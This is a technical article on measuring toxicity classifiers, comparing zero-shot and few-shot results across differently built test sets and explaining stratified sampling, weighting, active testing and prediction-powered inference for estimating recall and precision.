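Recall at a fixed false-positive rate doesn't depend on prevalence, but it does depend on which toxic texts are in the test set. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 6% of the toxic prompts in ToxicChat and 64% of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguous prompts, which were much rarer in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The tool scored 71.5% of the toxic prompts there above 0.5, but only 14.9% of those in ToxicChat. A test set of only the most and least toxic texts would have at least as large an advantage as LMSYS-Chat-1M.

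A small test set can't establish a very low false-positive rate, even if the classifier makes no mistakes on it. In a study commissioned by a software company, Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service for detecting fraud and bullying in messages. About half the test messages were harmful, and many of the harmless ones closely resembled harmful ones, so the set was balanced and still included hard cases. On English messages, precision was between 96% and 100% for each of the six types of harm.

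For payment fraud, the service made no false alarms on about 115 harmless messages, but the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate extends to 3.2%. Tuzhykov combined such upper limits with the lower limits for recall, and his cautious estimates of precision ranged from 8% to 20% if one message in 100 were harmful. Actual precision is probably higher, because recall and the false-positive rate are unlikely both to be at their worst limits. But lowering the upper limit on the false-positive rate to 0.1% would take about 3,800 harmless messages with no false alarms.

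Rarity also makes recall hard to measure. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, judged 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and found 27 that broke its rules, mostly those on sexual content and abuse. Bluesky's moderation service had labelled six of the 27, a recall of 22% (95% confidence interval about 11% to 41%). To measure precision, the researchers needed a separate sample of 1,000 posts that the service had already labelled, and they agreed with the label on 83.7% of them. That sample had equal numbers for each type of harm, so 83.7% isn't the service's overall precision. Weighted by how often the service uses each label, precision would be about 95%, because most of its labels are for pornography, where the researchers found no mistakes. For posts labelled "rude", the category closest to toxicity, precision was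 51%.

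## Zero-shot and few-shot results reported on different test sets

In the self-diagnosis test, the largest T5 model answered questions about toxicity with 87.3% accuracy without seeing any examples. Prabhumoye and colleagues used a model almost fifty times as large, gave it 32 labelled examples with each question, and got an AUC of 0.786. DeepMind's Gopher reached about 0.76 with 20 examples. The three tests had very little in common, so these figures don't show that a fairly small model without examples beats much larger models that have them.

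### Differences between the tests

Prabhumoye and colleagues used MT-NLG, a language model with 530 billion parameters. The result above comes from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of posts that people labelled for offensiveness and implied stereotypes.

| | T5 | MT-NLG | Gopher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 11 billion | 530 billion | 280 billion |
| Examples in the prompt | None | 32 | 20 |
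| Test texts | The 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring for each attribute | The corpus's entire test set | 10,000 random items from Civil Comments |
| Writer of the texts | GPT-2 | People | People |
| Labels | Perspective scores cut at 0.5 | Human | Human |
| Task | Six attributes, averaged | Offensiveness | Toxicity |
| Result | 87.3% accuracy | AUC 0.786, F1 0.822 | AUC about 0.76 |

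"Zero-shot" and "few-shot" describe only what is in the prompt, but these results also depended on labelled texts outside it. Schick, Udupa and Schütze used 2,000 labelled examples to set T5's threshold, and MT-NLG's 32 examples came from about 35,000 labelled posts.

T5 may have scored well because its test left out the middle cases. GPT-2's insults may also be cruder than people's, Perspective's labels may be easier to predict than human ones, or T5 may simply be better at answering yes-or-no questions. Other differences, such as the examples it was given, probably helped MT-NLG. With only one result from each test, many combinations of these effects would fit the figures equally well.

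The size of the gap is unclear because one result is an accuracy (87.3%) and the other is an AUC (0.786). These metrics can differ even for the same classifier on the same pool. In the bell-curve model, the classifier had an accuracy of 67% and an AUC of 0.73.

Accuracy and AUC can also change by very different amounts. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) trained a small Llama model to write less toxic text and then tested it as a classifier on 10,000 tweets. Its accuracy rose from 75.7% to 84.0%, but its AUC rose only from 0.689 to 0.709.

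Under the bell-curve model, a classifier with an AUC of 0.786 on a pool that is half toxic would be roughly 71% accurate on the whole pool, 85% on the top and bottom 20%, and 90% on the top and bottom 10%. T5's 87.3% lies between the last two figures, so T5 and MT-NLG could be about equally good if the choice of texts were the only difference between the tests.

MT-NLG's F1 of 0.822 is also less impressive than it looks, because 57.8% of the posts in the test set are offensive. A program that called every post offensive would have a precision of 0.578, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.733. BERT had an F1 of 0.729 in the same experiment, although its AUC of 0.51 means it could barely tell the two classes apart.

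The high share of offensive posts also makes the full test set unrepresentative. Results from Prabhumoye and colleagues show how much the mix of posts can affect a score. Only 9.6% of the posts in the corpus's test set count as lewd, and MT-NLG's F1 for detecting them was 0.45. When the researchers discarded enough of the other posts to make the classes equal in size, F1 rose to 0.75, while AUC rose only from 0.75 to 0.78.

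The corpus's vocabulary is also unusual. About 85% of the offensive posts contain at least one word from a combined list of 3,173 potentially offensive terms, but so do 75% of the inoffensive ones. A classifier that relies mainly on such words would do badly on this test set but could do well on the texts that Perspective scores highest and lowest. MT-NLG's task may therefore have been harder than T5's for reasons unrelated to middle cases.

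Of the three test sets, the random sample of news-site comments used to test Gopher is the closest to ordinary text. DeepMind's researchers found that the smaller models in the Gopher family performed at or below chance on it. Gopher itself still scored well below classifiers trained to detect toxicity.

### Choosing examples for each post

Prabhumoye and colleagues wrote each example as a post followed by the question "Does this post contain offensive language?" and the answer Yes or No. For a new post, they took whichever answer MT-NLG gave the higher probability, so they didn't need to tune a threshold.

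For each test post, the method took as examples the 16 offensive and 16 inoffensive posts in the corpus's training set that were most similar to it. Using equal numbers kept the mix of labels from giving a clue to the answer. The researchers also removed training posts that were nearly identical to a test post.

In the first version of the paper, the search used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The revised version used TF-IDF, which compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones. AUC on the offensiveness task barely changed, from 0.788 to 0.786, but F1 rose from 0.792 to 0.822.

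Examples chosen this way can do a lot to help identify the right answer. In the revised paper, Prabhumoye and colleagues tried a simple rule that uses no large language model. It finds the 16 most similar posts in each class and picks the class whose posts are closer on average. In recognising intentional insults, the rule had an AUC of 0.794, slightly better than MT-NLG's 0.776 with the same examples. The first version of the paper had reported 0.61 for the rule.

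The researchers trace the rule's success to names and nouns that the corpus uses mostly in posts with one label. On average, a test post shared 11.4 such words with its examples of the correct class and 7.8 with those of the other class. To remove this clue, they chose examples so that both classes were equally similar to the test post. The rule then did worse than chance, but MT-NLG still had an AUC of 0.742. So MT-NLG did more than match words, though it may have benefited a little from the clue. T5 had no similar posts to compare.

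When the few-shot method had only 100 labelled posts to choose from instead of 35,000, MT-NLG's AUC for intentional insults fell from 0.772 to 0.734. The method could therefore work with far fewer labels than the 2,000 that Schick and colleagues used in their zero-shot test, although theirs came free from Perspective.

Randomising some of the labels in the prompt lowered MT-NLG's AUC only from 0.772 to 0.764. The paper describes the randomisation in two ways, one implying that a quarter of the labels were wrong and the other that half were. When the researchers reversed every label, AUC fell to 0.363, which means MT-NLG tended to follow the reversed rule. When they kept the labels but removed the text of the examples, AUC fell to 0.531, close to chance. The prompt evidently had to include similar posts with labels that were right at least about half the time.

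The results were weaker on the other dataset, HASOC, where a quarter of the English test posts contain hateful, offensive or profane language. MT-NLG's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.60. A keyword list scored 0.57, and a system trained on the dataset scored 0.79. Performance therefore depended heavily on the test set, even with the same model and prompting method.

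### Zero-shot prompts on human-labelled posts

In the first version of the paper, Prabhumoye and colleagues also compared zero-shot and few-shot prompting at recognising intentional insults, using the same posts and human labels for both.

| Model | Zero-shot AUC | 32-shot AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron, 1.3 billion parameters | 0.534 | 0.645 |
| MT-NLG, 530 billion parameters | 0.552 | 0.772 |

Without examples, even the larger model was close to chance. This is strong evidence that examples help, at least for models of that period and when the examples are chosen by similarity. A badly placed threshold can't explain the zero-shot result, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

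MT-NLG's zero-shot result is also much worse than T5's, and extreme sampling alone is unlikely to explain the difference. In the bell-curve model, a classifier with an AUC of 0.552 on the whole pool would be about 58% accurate on the top and bottom 10%, and still only about 63% accurate on the top and bottom 0.4%. T5 reached 87%, so it must have had some other advantage, such as easier texts, more predictable labels or a better understanding of the question. Intentional insults may also be harder to recognise than some of the six attributes in the self-diagnosis test, because the label depends on what the writer meant.

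*Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference* (Wang and Chang, 2022) is the closest thing to a repeat of the self-diagnosis test without extreme sampling. Wang and Chang asked the same kind of yes-or-no question of GPT-2 large, one size below the GPT2-XL model in the original test. Their texts came from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, HateXplain and a 2019 competition on offensive tweets, all with human labels. The table gives macro-F1 scores, and they give 0.50 as the score for random guessing.

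| Test set | GPT-2 large, yes-or-no question | List of offensive words |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HateXplain | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2019 competition | 0.53 | 0.65 |

These scores are close to chance even though Wang and Chang used the best prompt they had found for each dataset. On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, the best prompt was "Does the above text exhibit intentional offensiveness or toxicity?" The score there was 0.47 with a question that used the 2021 test's description of severe toxicity, and 0.35 with one that used a longer list of adjectives. Larger versions of GPT-2 were not clearly better than smaller ones at answering the yes-or-no question, whereas performance in the self-diagnosis test rose with model size.

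If the self-diagnosis test used the top and bottom 10% of its pool, GPT2-XL's accuracy on the whole pool would be about 61% by the earlier estimate. The macro-F1 of 0.55 on the Social Bias Inference Corpus is roughly comparable with that 61%, because macro-F1 equals accuracy when the classes are the same size and the classifier makes equally many mistakes in each. Leaving out the middle of the pool could therefore explain a good part of the difference between the two studies, but probably not all of it.

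The rest could have several causes. GPT-2 large is smaller than GPT2-XL, and it classified human writing and was scored against human labels. HateXplain also has a narrower target. Wang and Chang note that it doesn't count an insult without discriminatory content as hate speech, so a model that recognised every insult would still make many mistakes.

The threshold may matter too. Wang and Chang describe choosing whichever of Yes and No is more probable, whereas Schick and colleagues tuned their threshold. For offensive posts alone, GPT-2 large had an F1 of only 0.26 on HateXplain and 0.31 on the competition tweets, which suggests that it predicted No too often. A lower threshold for Yes could have raised these scores. Without an AUC, we can't tell whether the model ranked the posts poorly or ranked them well but had a poor threshold.

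Wang and Chang also tried another zero-shot method, which compares a post's probability after an instruction to write something toxic with its probability after an instruction to write something harmless. Its macro-F1 was between 0.48 and 0.54. Adding a few unlabelled posts from the same dataset raised it to between 0.57 and 0.60. Examples can therefore help just by showing a model what the texts look like, which is consistent with wrong labels doing little harm to MT-NLG's results.

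### Do newer models still need examples?

The models in these early tests had mostly learned to complete text. Developers now also train chat models to follow instructions, which should reduce the need for examples that show what kind of answer to give.

Zhang and colleagues measured how instruction training affects zero-shot classification. They gave several models 10,000 texts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, and asked them to answer 1 if a text was harmful and 0 if not. Llama-3.1-8B without instruction training flagged every toxic text but also 53% of the others. The version with instruction training also flagged every toxic text, but only 1.1% of the others. The two models' AUCs were 0.734 and 0.995, respectively.

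An AUC of 0.995, which seems to leave almost no room for improvement from examples, depends on the test set. Zhang and colleagues tested a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on ToxiGen and on 10,000 randomly selected tweets from ImplicitHate, a dataset of hate speech that is often indirect. Its AUC was 0.929 on ToxiGen and 0.689 on the tweets. Both tests were zero-shot, so examples in the prompt don't explain the 24-point gap. The gap is larger than the 22 points that MT-NLG gained from 32 examples.

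The ToxiGen texts may have been particularly easy. Some of the inputs Zhang and colleagues print contain two or three statements on the same theme, which gives a model several chances to detect hostility. They don't say how they selected the 10,000 texts. They also don't say what prompt they used for the tweets, so its wording could also have contributed to the gap.

Their ToxiGen AUCs are also not quite the same measure as MT-NLG's. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct correctly classified 90.5% of the toxic texts and 95.3% of the others, and the average of these is its reported AUC of 0.929. The same holds for the other models, so the researchers apparently calculated AUC from the answers 0 and 1, not from probabilities that could rank the texts more finely.

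Zhuo, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Combating Toxic Language*, compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts on the same test set of 19,651 comments by software developers, mostly from code reviews. People had labelled about 19% of the comments toxic. The zero-shot prompt asked whether any part of a comment was rude, offensive or disrespectful. The few-shot prompt added three toxic and three non-toxic examples.

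| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Precision for toxic comments | Recall for toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Zero-shot | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 | Few-shot | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Zero-shot | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Few-shot | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-chat | Zero-shot | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-chat | Few-shot | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

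Adding examples to the prompt lowered accuracy for all three models. GPT-4.1 found the same share of toxic comments as it did without examples but flagged more harmless ones. Gemini found more toxic comments but flagged 28% of the harmless ones, up from 4%. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that labeled every comment harmless would score about 0.81, and GPT-4.1 did little better than that even without examples.

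Zhuo and colleagues' two sets of results both favour the zero-shot prompt, but they disagree on the size of the drop, which is therefore uncertain. Besides accuracy, they report how many comments each model got right with only one of the two prompts. GPT-4.1 got 447 right only without examples and 331 only with them. The difference is 116 comments, or 0.6% of the test set, but the accuracy figures differ by four points. For Gemini, the counts imply a drop of about 9 points, while the accuracy figures show 16.

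The choice of examples may explain why they hurt these models but helped MT-NLG. Zhuo and colleagues picked six at random from a different dataset and used the same six for every comment. If that dataset's labellers defined toxicity differently, the examples could have led the models to apply the wrong standard. MT-NLG's prompts contained 32 posts similar to the one being classified, from the same corpus and labelled by the same rules. Repeating the experiment on the same comments with examples chosen that way would better test whether newer models need examples.

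Labelled data was useful for this task. ToxiCR, a classifier that other researchers had trained on the developer comments, had an accuracy of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.89 for toxic comments, while the best F1 from any prompted model was 0.56. The people who labelled the comments had followed detailed rules, under which swearing counts as toxic but calling one's own work "dumb" does not. A one-sentence prompt doesn't convey these rules, and six examples can illustrate only a few of them.

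These experiments don't settle whether examples help the models of late 2026. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 1.5 Flash are several generations old, and Zhang and colleagues tested only small models with zero-shot prompts. The safest reading is that instruction training has made examples less necessary for showing a model how to answer, but that they may still help show it what a particular platform considers toxic, provided they follow that platform's rules.

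### Testing both prompts on both samples

Separating the effect of the prompt from the effect of the sample takes four results instead of two. Researchers would test one model with a zero-shot prompt and a few-shot prompt, each on an extreme sample and a random sample from the same pool. Prabhumoye and colleagues ran both prompts on an entire test set for intentional insults, which in effect supplies the two random-sample results. The results for an extreme sample of the same posts are missing.

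The experiment needs only one set of labeled comments. Suppose researchers have 10,000 randomly chosen comments with human labels and reference scores. They use the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring comments as the extreme sample. The model classifies all 10,000 comments once with each prompt, and the researchers calculate its accuracy and AUC for the full 10,000 and again for the 2,000.

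The zero-shot and few-shot prompts should ask the same question, and the few-shot examples should come from comments outside the test. For each prompt, the researchers would tune one threshold on a separate random set and use it for both samples. Tuning a new threshold for the extremes would change the classifier as well as the test. They should report AUC alongside accuracy, because the extreme sample will probably contain a larger share of toxic comments than the pool.

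Scoring the same answers against machine labels would also show how much of the self-diagnosis result comes from using Perspective to label the texts. Repeating the experiment on GPT-2 texts would show whether machine-written toxicity is easier to recognise.

The bell-curve model gives a rough idea of what the four results might be if we assume that examples in the prompt raise the correlation between the model's scores and the reference scores from 0.3 to 0.5, and that the extreme sample is the top and bottom 10%.

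| | Random sample | Extreme sample |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60% | 71% |
| Few-shot | 67% | 84% |

The same improvement in the classifier produces both gains, so the larger gain on the extreme sample doesn't mean that few-shot examples are especially useful for extreme texts. If one team published only the zero-shot result on the extreme sample (71%) and another published only the few-shot result on the random sample (67%), readers might conclude that the examples had made the model worse.

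## How to draw an evaluation set

Two teams can avoid that mistake by testing on samples that represent the same population of texts. Designing a test set therefore starts with choosing the population the result is meant to describe, such as all comments posted on one site in one month.

Whether to count each comment once or weight it by views depends on what the test is meant to measure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of harmful content on its platform. Pinterest counts views rather than posts, so an image seen 10,000 times counts 10,000 times as much as one seen once. A site could weight a classifier's recall the same way, and missing one widely read insult would then lower recall more than missing a hundred that nobody saw. For estimating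 moderators' workload, it makes more sense to count each comment once, because a comment takes about as long to check however many people have read it.

### Simple random samples

In a simple random sample, every text in the population has the same chance of selection. The sample needs no reference scores or weights, and the classifier's accuracy on it is unbiased, meaning that over many such samples it would average out to the classifier's accuracy on the population.

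However, random samples contain few toxic texts. At the 0.7% average prevalence in HateDay, a sample of 20,000 tweets would contain about 140 hateful ones. With three annotators per tweet, finding each hateful tweet would take over 400 judgements. If a classifier caught 60% of those 140, the 95% confidence interval for its recall would still extend about 8 percentage points either way.

The same problem occurs on a smaller budget with the invented pool of 100,000 comments. The pool contains 4,000 toxic comments, and the classifier's true recall is 59% and its true precision 53%. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 40 toxic comments, so the margin of error for recall would be about 15 percentage points.

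### Sampling from every score range

To draw a stratified sample, researchers divide the pool into groups, here the four ranges of the reference score, and sample randomly from each. They can then label more of the texts likely to be toxic and use weights to restore the proportions of the pool.

Let W_h be the share of the pool in range h, n_h the number of texts labelled there, and p_h the share of those that are toxic. The estimated prevalence is

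p = Σ W_h × p_h

and its variance is approximately

Var(p) ≈ Σ W_h² × p_h(1 − p_h)/n_h

If the sample includes a large share of the texts in a range, that range's term is multiplied by 1 − n_h/N_h, where N_h is the total number of texts in that range.

Suppose the researchers label 250 comments from each range of the example pool.

| Score range | Share of pool | Comments that each labelled one stands for | Toxic comments expected in the sample |
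|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 90% | 360 | 1.25 |
| Second | 7% | 28 | 50 |
| Third | 2% | 8 | 150 |
| Highest | 1% | 4 | 237.5 |

About 44% of the sample is toxic, but the weighted estimate is 0.90 × 0.005 + 0.07 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.04, the correct prevalence.

Recall and precision are ratios of weighted totals. Let c_h be the share of labelled comments in range h that are toxic and caught by the classifier, and f_h the share that it flags, rightly or wrongly. Then

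recall = Σ W_h c_h / Σ W_h p_h

precision = Σ W_h c_h / Σ W_h f_h

Averaging each range's recall with the weights W_h is a mistake. In this pool it would give 23% instead of 59%, because the lowest range would get 90% of the weight but holds only 11% of the toxic comments.

This sample is weakest in the lowest range, where it should contain only one or two toxic comments to represent the 450 toxic comments in that range. If the other three ranges come out exactly as expected and the classifier misses every toxic comment sampled from the lowest, the recall estimate is 64% when the sample contains no toxic comments from that range, 58% when it contains one, 53% when it contains two and 49% when it contains three. The chance of drawing none is 29%.

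Moving labels to the lowest range helps. To adapt the variance formula for recall, each toxic comment gets the value 1 − R if the classifier catches it and −R if it doesn't, where R is the recall, and each non-toxic comment gets 0. The variance of these values within a range replaces p_h(1 − p_h), and the final sum is divided by the squared prevalence. Precision works the same way, with flagged comments in place of toxic ones. The table gives 95% margins of error for four ways to allocate 1,000 labels.

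| Labels per range, lowest to highest | Toxic comments expected | Margin for recall | Margin for precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 40 | ±15 points | ±15 points |
| 900, 70, 20, 10 | 40 | ±14 | ±13 |
| 250, 250, 250, 250 | 439 | ±12 | ±15 |
| 600, 250, 100, 50 | 160 | ±10 | ±10 |

The equal split finds more toxic comments than the other splits, but most of them come from the top two ranges, where extra labels add little information. The last row is close to Neyman allocation, the best possible division for recall, which gives each range labels in proportion to W_h times the standard deviation within the range. To narrow the margin for recall to 5 points, researchers would need about 3,700 labels divided this way, compared with about 9,300 drawn at random.

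Neyman allocation requires the standard deviation within each group, which evaluators can't know before labelling anything. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, consider it generally infeasible for this reason and divide labels in proportion to the size of each group. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, also recommend a proportional split as a starting point. They tested sampling designs on sets of language-model answers that people had already judged in full, so they could compare every estimate with the true value. On the sets that recorded which answer people preferred, sampling without score ranges gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling proportionally from ten score ranges.

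Using the scores to divide the labels among the ranges was riskier. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect on error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the automatic scores in the top range were almost 1, so the method cut that range's labels from 25 to five, but people rejected 23% of the answers there.

Unlike preferences, though, toxic comments are rare. In the example pool, a proportional split barely improves on random sampling for recall. A reasonable compromise is to label a small pilot sample, then give the upper ranges more than their proportional share of labels while still putting at least half of all labels in the lowest range, even if it looks clean.

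*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a more encouraging result for an equal split. It repeatedly drew 60 texts from each tenth of the score scale and compared the weighted estimates with those from random samples. The equal split reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014 and the spread of the precision estimates from 0.045 to 0.036. The classifier had a recall of 95%, so probably few positive texts had low scores, where finding just one can change the estimate substantially.

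Researchers can also divide the pool by whether the classifier flagged each comment, which requires no human labelling. In the example, labelling 500 of the 4,431 flagged comments would measure precision to within about 4 percentage points. Measuring recall would still require finding the toxic comments among the 95,569 that the classifier didn't flag.

### Why weights can't repair an extreme sample

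Weighting works because each labelled text represents others that could have been chosen in its place. A sample of only the most and least toxic texts can't represent the middle of the ranking, because texts there had no chance of being selected. If p(x) is the probability of meeting text x in use and q(x) is the probability of selecting it for the test, *Active Risk Estimation* (Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues, 2010) requires q(x) to be above zero wherever p(x) is. The weight p(x)/q(x) is undefined when q(x) is zero.

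Suppose researchers label 500 comments from each end of the example pool and weight them correctly. They would estimate recall at about 68%, which is right for the 91,000 comments in the lowest and highest ranges. But the other 9,000 comments include 2,600 of the 4,000 toxic ones. With no labels or classifier results for those 9,000, they could say only that recall on the whole pool was between 9% and 96%.

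Researchers who have only an extreme sample can repair the test by collecting more data. If the sample contains every text ranked above one cutoff and every text ranked below a lower one, each of those texts had a selection probability of 1 and represents only itself. The researchers can then keep them all and add a random sample of the texts between the two cutoffs.

If the 20,000 extreme texts in the self-diagnosis test came from a pool of 60,000, they would count for one third of the accuracy on the whole pool, and the middle texts would count for two thirds. A random sample of 500 middle texts would be enough to estimate accuracy on the pool to within about 3 points. Schick, Udupa and Schütze wouldn't have needed new labels, because Perspective had already scored the texts.

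### Labelling doubtful texts more often

When labels are limited, the most useful texts for measuring a classifier's accuracy are often the ones left out of a sample of only the most and least toxic examples. The classifier will label almost all obvious insults and pleasantries correctly, so having another one labeled for the test set adds little information.

Sawade and colleagues worked out the best selection probabilities for estimating an error rate. Let R be the error rate that the classifier's own probabilities imply, and c its confidence in its answer to a particular text. The chance of selecting that text should be proportional to

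√((1 − 2R)(1 − c) + R²)

With R = 0.04, a text on which the classifier is 50% confident is about 14 times as likely to enter the sample as one on which it is 99.9% confident. When the researchers average the errors, they give the first text about one fourteenth the weight of the second. The R² term gives even a text with 100% confidence some chance of selection.

On a spam filter with an error rate of about 2.5%, 70 labels chosen this way gave roughly the same accuracy as 200 random ones. But the method did worse than random sampling for a naive Bayes classifier, an older type whose confidence scores are often far too high, because the sampling rule rarely selected the classifier's confident mistakes.

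*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) chooses texts one at a time, using the labels collected so far to improve the next choice. A separate model, the surrogate, predicts where the classifier is likely to be wrong. The surrogate shouldn't simply copy the classifier, or it will make the same mistakes.

Without weights, this selection would make the classifier look worse than it is, the opposite of the bias in an extreme sample. For the m-th of M labels from a pool of N texts, the method multiplies the error by

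v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1)

where q is the probability with which that text was chosen from those remaining. If all the remaining texts are equally likely, q is 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. A text that was less likely than average to be chosen gets a larger weight. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same correction to the evaluation of language models.

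Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, at Amazon, combine the two ideas by drawing doubtful cases more often within each group of a stratified sample. On predictions of credit-card default with 500 labels, their method was 1.42 times as efficient as random sampling, compared with 1.11 for stratifying alone and 1.02 for favouring doubtful cases alone. But on images of handwritten digits with 80 labels, the combination was only 2.20 times as efficient as random sampling, compared with 3.44 for favouring doubtful cases alone.

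Pinterest uses unequal sampling every day in content moderation, although to measure how common harmful content is rather than to test a classifier. Dobi and colleagues draw items with probability proportional to

number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

and divide by that probability when they calculate prevalence. The constant keeps low-scoring items in play. In three policy areas, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as large a share of harmful items as samples drawn by views alone.

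The scores guide the sampling but are never used as labels, so a worse risk model should make the estimates less precise without biasing them. In a simulation where the risk model deteriorated severely, the confidence intervals widened by 63% while the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value. The intervals became almost three times as wide when the simulation made sampling depend too strongly on the scores, by raising them to the fourth power, because the few harmful items with low scores received very large weights.

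All of these methods can fail on confident mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), which tests automatic judges of harmful chatbot responses, reports an audit where people found ten harmful responses that the judge had confidently missed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of the ten, the same one. A stronger model used as the surrogate could therefore overlook many of the same texts, which is a good reason to select part of any sample purely at random. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) mixes a small amount of uniform sampling into every choice.

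### Combining human and machine labels

Machine labels are cheap enough to cover the whole pool, but they can be badly wrong. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, the language model Claude Haiku labelled 1.25 million comments from Civil Comments and flagged 22.3% of them as toxic. Its labels had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.25 with the human labels, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

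If researchers know the machine's recall r and false-positive rate f, they can correct the share it flags with the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true prevalence = (share flagged − f)/(r − f)

Haiku's recall was 0.651 and its false-positive rate was 0.188, which gives (0.223 − 0.188)/(0.651 − 0.188), or 7.6%. The formula corrects only the total and doesn't show which labels are wrong, so Haiku's labels would still be a poor answer key for testing another classifier.

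Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a small set of human labels to correct a result based on many machine labels. To estimate a classifier's accuracy, researchers take three steps:

1. They measure the classifier's accuracy against machine labels on the whole pool.
2. On a random sample with both kinds of label, they measure how much higher accuracy is against the machine labels than against the human ones.
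3. They subtract this difference from the first figure.

In the example pool, suppose the machine labels every comment in the top two score ranges toxic and all the others non-toxic. The classifier agrees with 96.7% of these labels. On a random sample of 1,000 comments that also have human labels, its accuracy should be about 0.4 points lower against the human labels than against the machine labels. Subtracting this difference from 96.7% gives a corrected estimate of 96.3%, which matches the true figure.

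The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(s_d²/n + s_m²/N), where s_d² is the variance of the difference on the n comments with human labels, and s_m² is the variance of the machine-based results on the N comments without them. N is usually so large that the second term hardly matters. The margin then depends on how often human and machine labels disagree (2.7% of comments here). Without the machine labels, it would depend on how often the classifier is wrong (3.7%). Using the machine labels reduces the margin modestly, from about 1.2 points to 1.0.

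The method makes no assumption about how accurate the machine labels are, but it assumes that the comments with human labels come from the same population as the rest, and that the machine labeller was not trained on those human labels. Sampling only the most and least toxic comments for human labelling would break the first assumption. The machine labels are wrong for 0.5% of comments in the lowest range and 5% in the highest, but for 20% and 40% in the two middle ranges, so a correction measured only in the lowest and highest ranges would miss most of the errors.

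*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) calculates the correction separately within each group of a stratified sample. It also adjusts how much it relies on the machine labels in each group, which helps when those labels are more reliable for some texts than for others. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine the correction with active testing, but they tried it on tabular data and images, not toxic text.

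These refinements may not be worth the trouble if the sample is already stratified by score. Liu and colleagues found that when the pool was divided into ten score ranges, even the best possible linear correction reduced mean squared error by only 1% to 5%. Both methods use the same information in the scores. For most teams testing a toxicity classifier, a stratified sample with human labels and correct weights should be enough.

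### Labels and thresholds

The labels should come from people who can't see the reference scores. Using Perspective to choose which comments to label is harmless if every comment has a known chance of selection and Perspective doesn't also supply the labels. *SIRF* (2026), which presents a model for content-risk control, uses the live moderation system's outcomes as labels and has people recheck a random sample. This takes less human labeling, but any mistakes the live system made outside that sample stay in the labels.

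Several people should label each text, since many toxicity judgements are disputed. The researchers should publish the individual votes and state how they settled disagreements. In the audit in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, two annotators worked independently, and one of them, named before the labels were final, decided the 29 cases on which they differed. For HateDay, Tonneau and colleagues had annotators practise on batches of 100 posts until their agreement reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. Such practice makes labels more consistent with the written rules, but not necessarily closer to what an untrained reader would say.

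Weights magnify labelling errors. In the equal split above, one harmless comment from the lowest range that an annotator wrongly marks as toxic adds 360 toxic comments to the estimate and can lower recall by 5 points. Researchers should therefore recheck the labels in that range especially carefully. They should recheck comments marked harmless as well as those marked toxic, because otherwise they would correct harmless comments wrongly marked toxic but miss toxic comments wrongly marked harmless. When a figure moves suddenly, Dobi and colleagues send the harmful items with the most influence on the estimate to experts. They also have people check a random subsample every day.

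Researchers should choose the classifier's threshold using separate texts with the same mix as the population. If they tune it for accuracy on a set that is half toxic, the best threshold is the score at which toxic and non-toxic texts are equally common. If the mix within each class stayed the same but only 4% of the pool were toxic, only about 4% of the texts at that score would be toxic, so the classifier would flag far too many non-toxic texts.

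The tuning set also must not contain near-copies of test texts. When Hu and colleagues prepared prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, they grouped similar ones and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set.

### Reporting the result

A reader needs the sampling rule next to the headline figure, not in an appendix. For the example pool, with the 600, 250, 100 and 50 split, a complete statement could be quite short:

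*We drew 1,000 comments at random within four score ranges from the 100,000 posted in March and weighted them to match that month's comments. Three people labelled each one. At a threshold set on separate comments from February, recall was 59% (95% confidence interval 49% to 68%) and precision was 53% (42% to 63%).*

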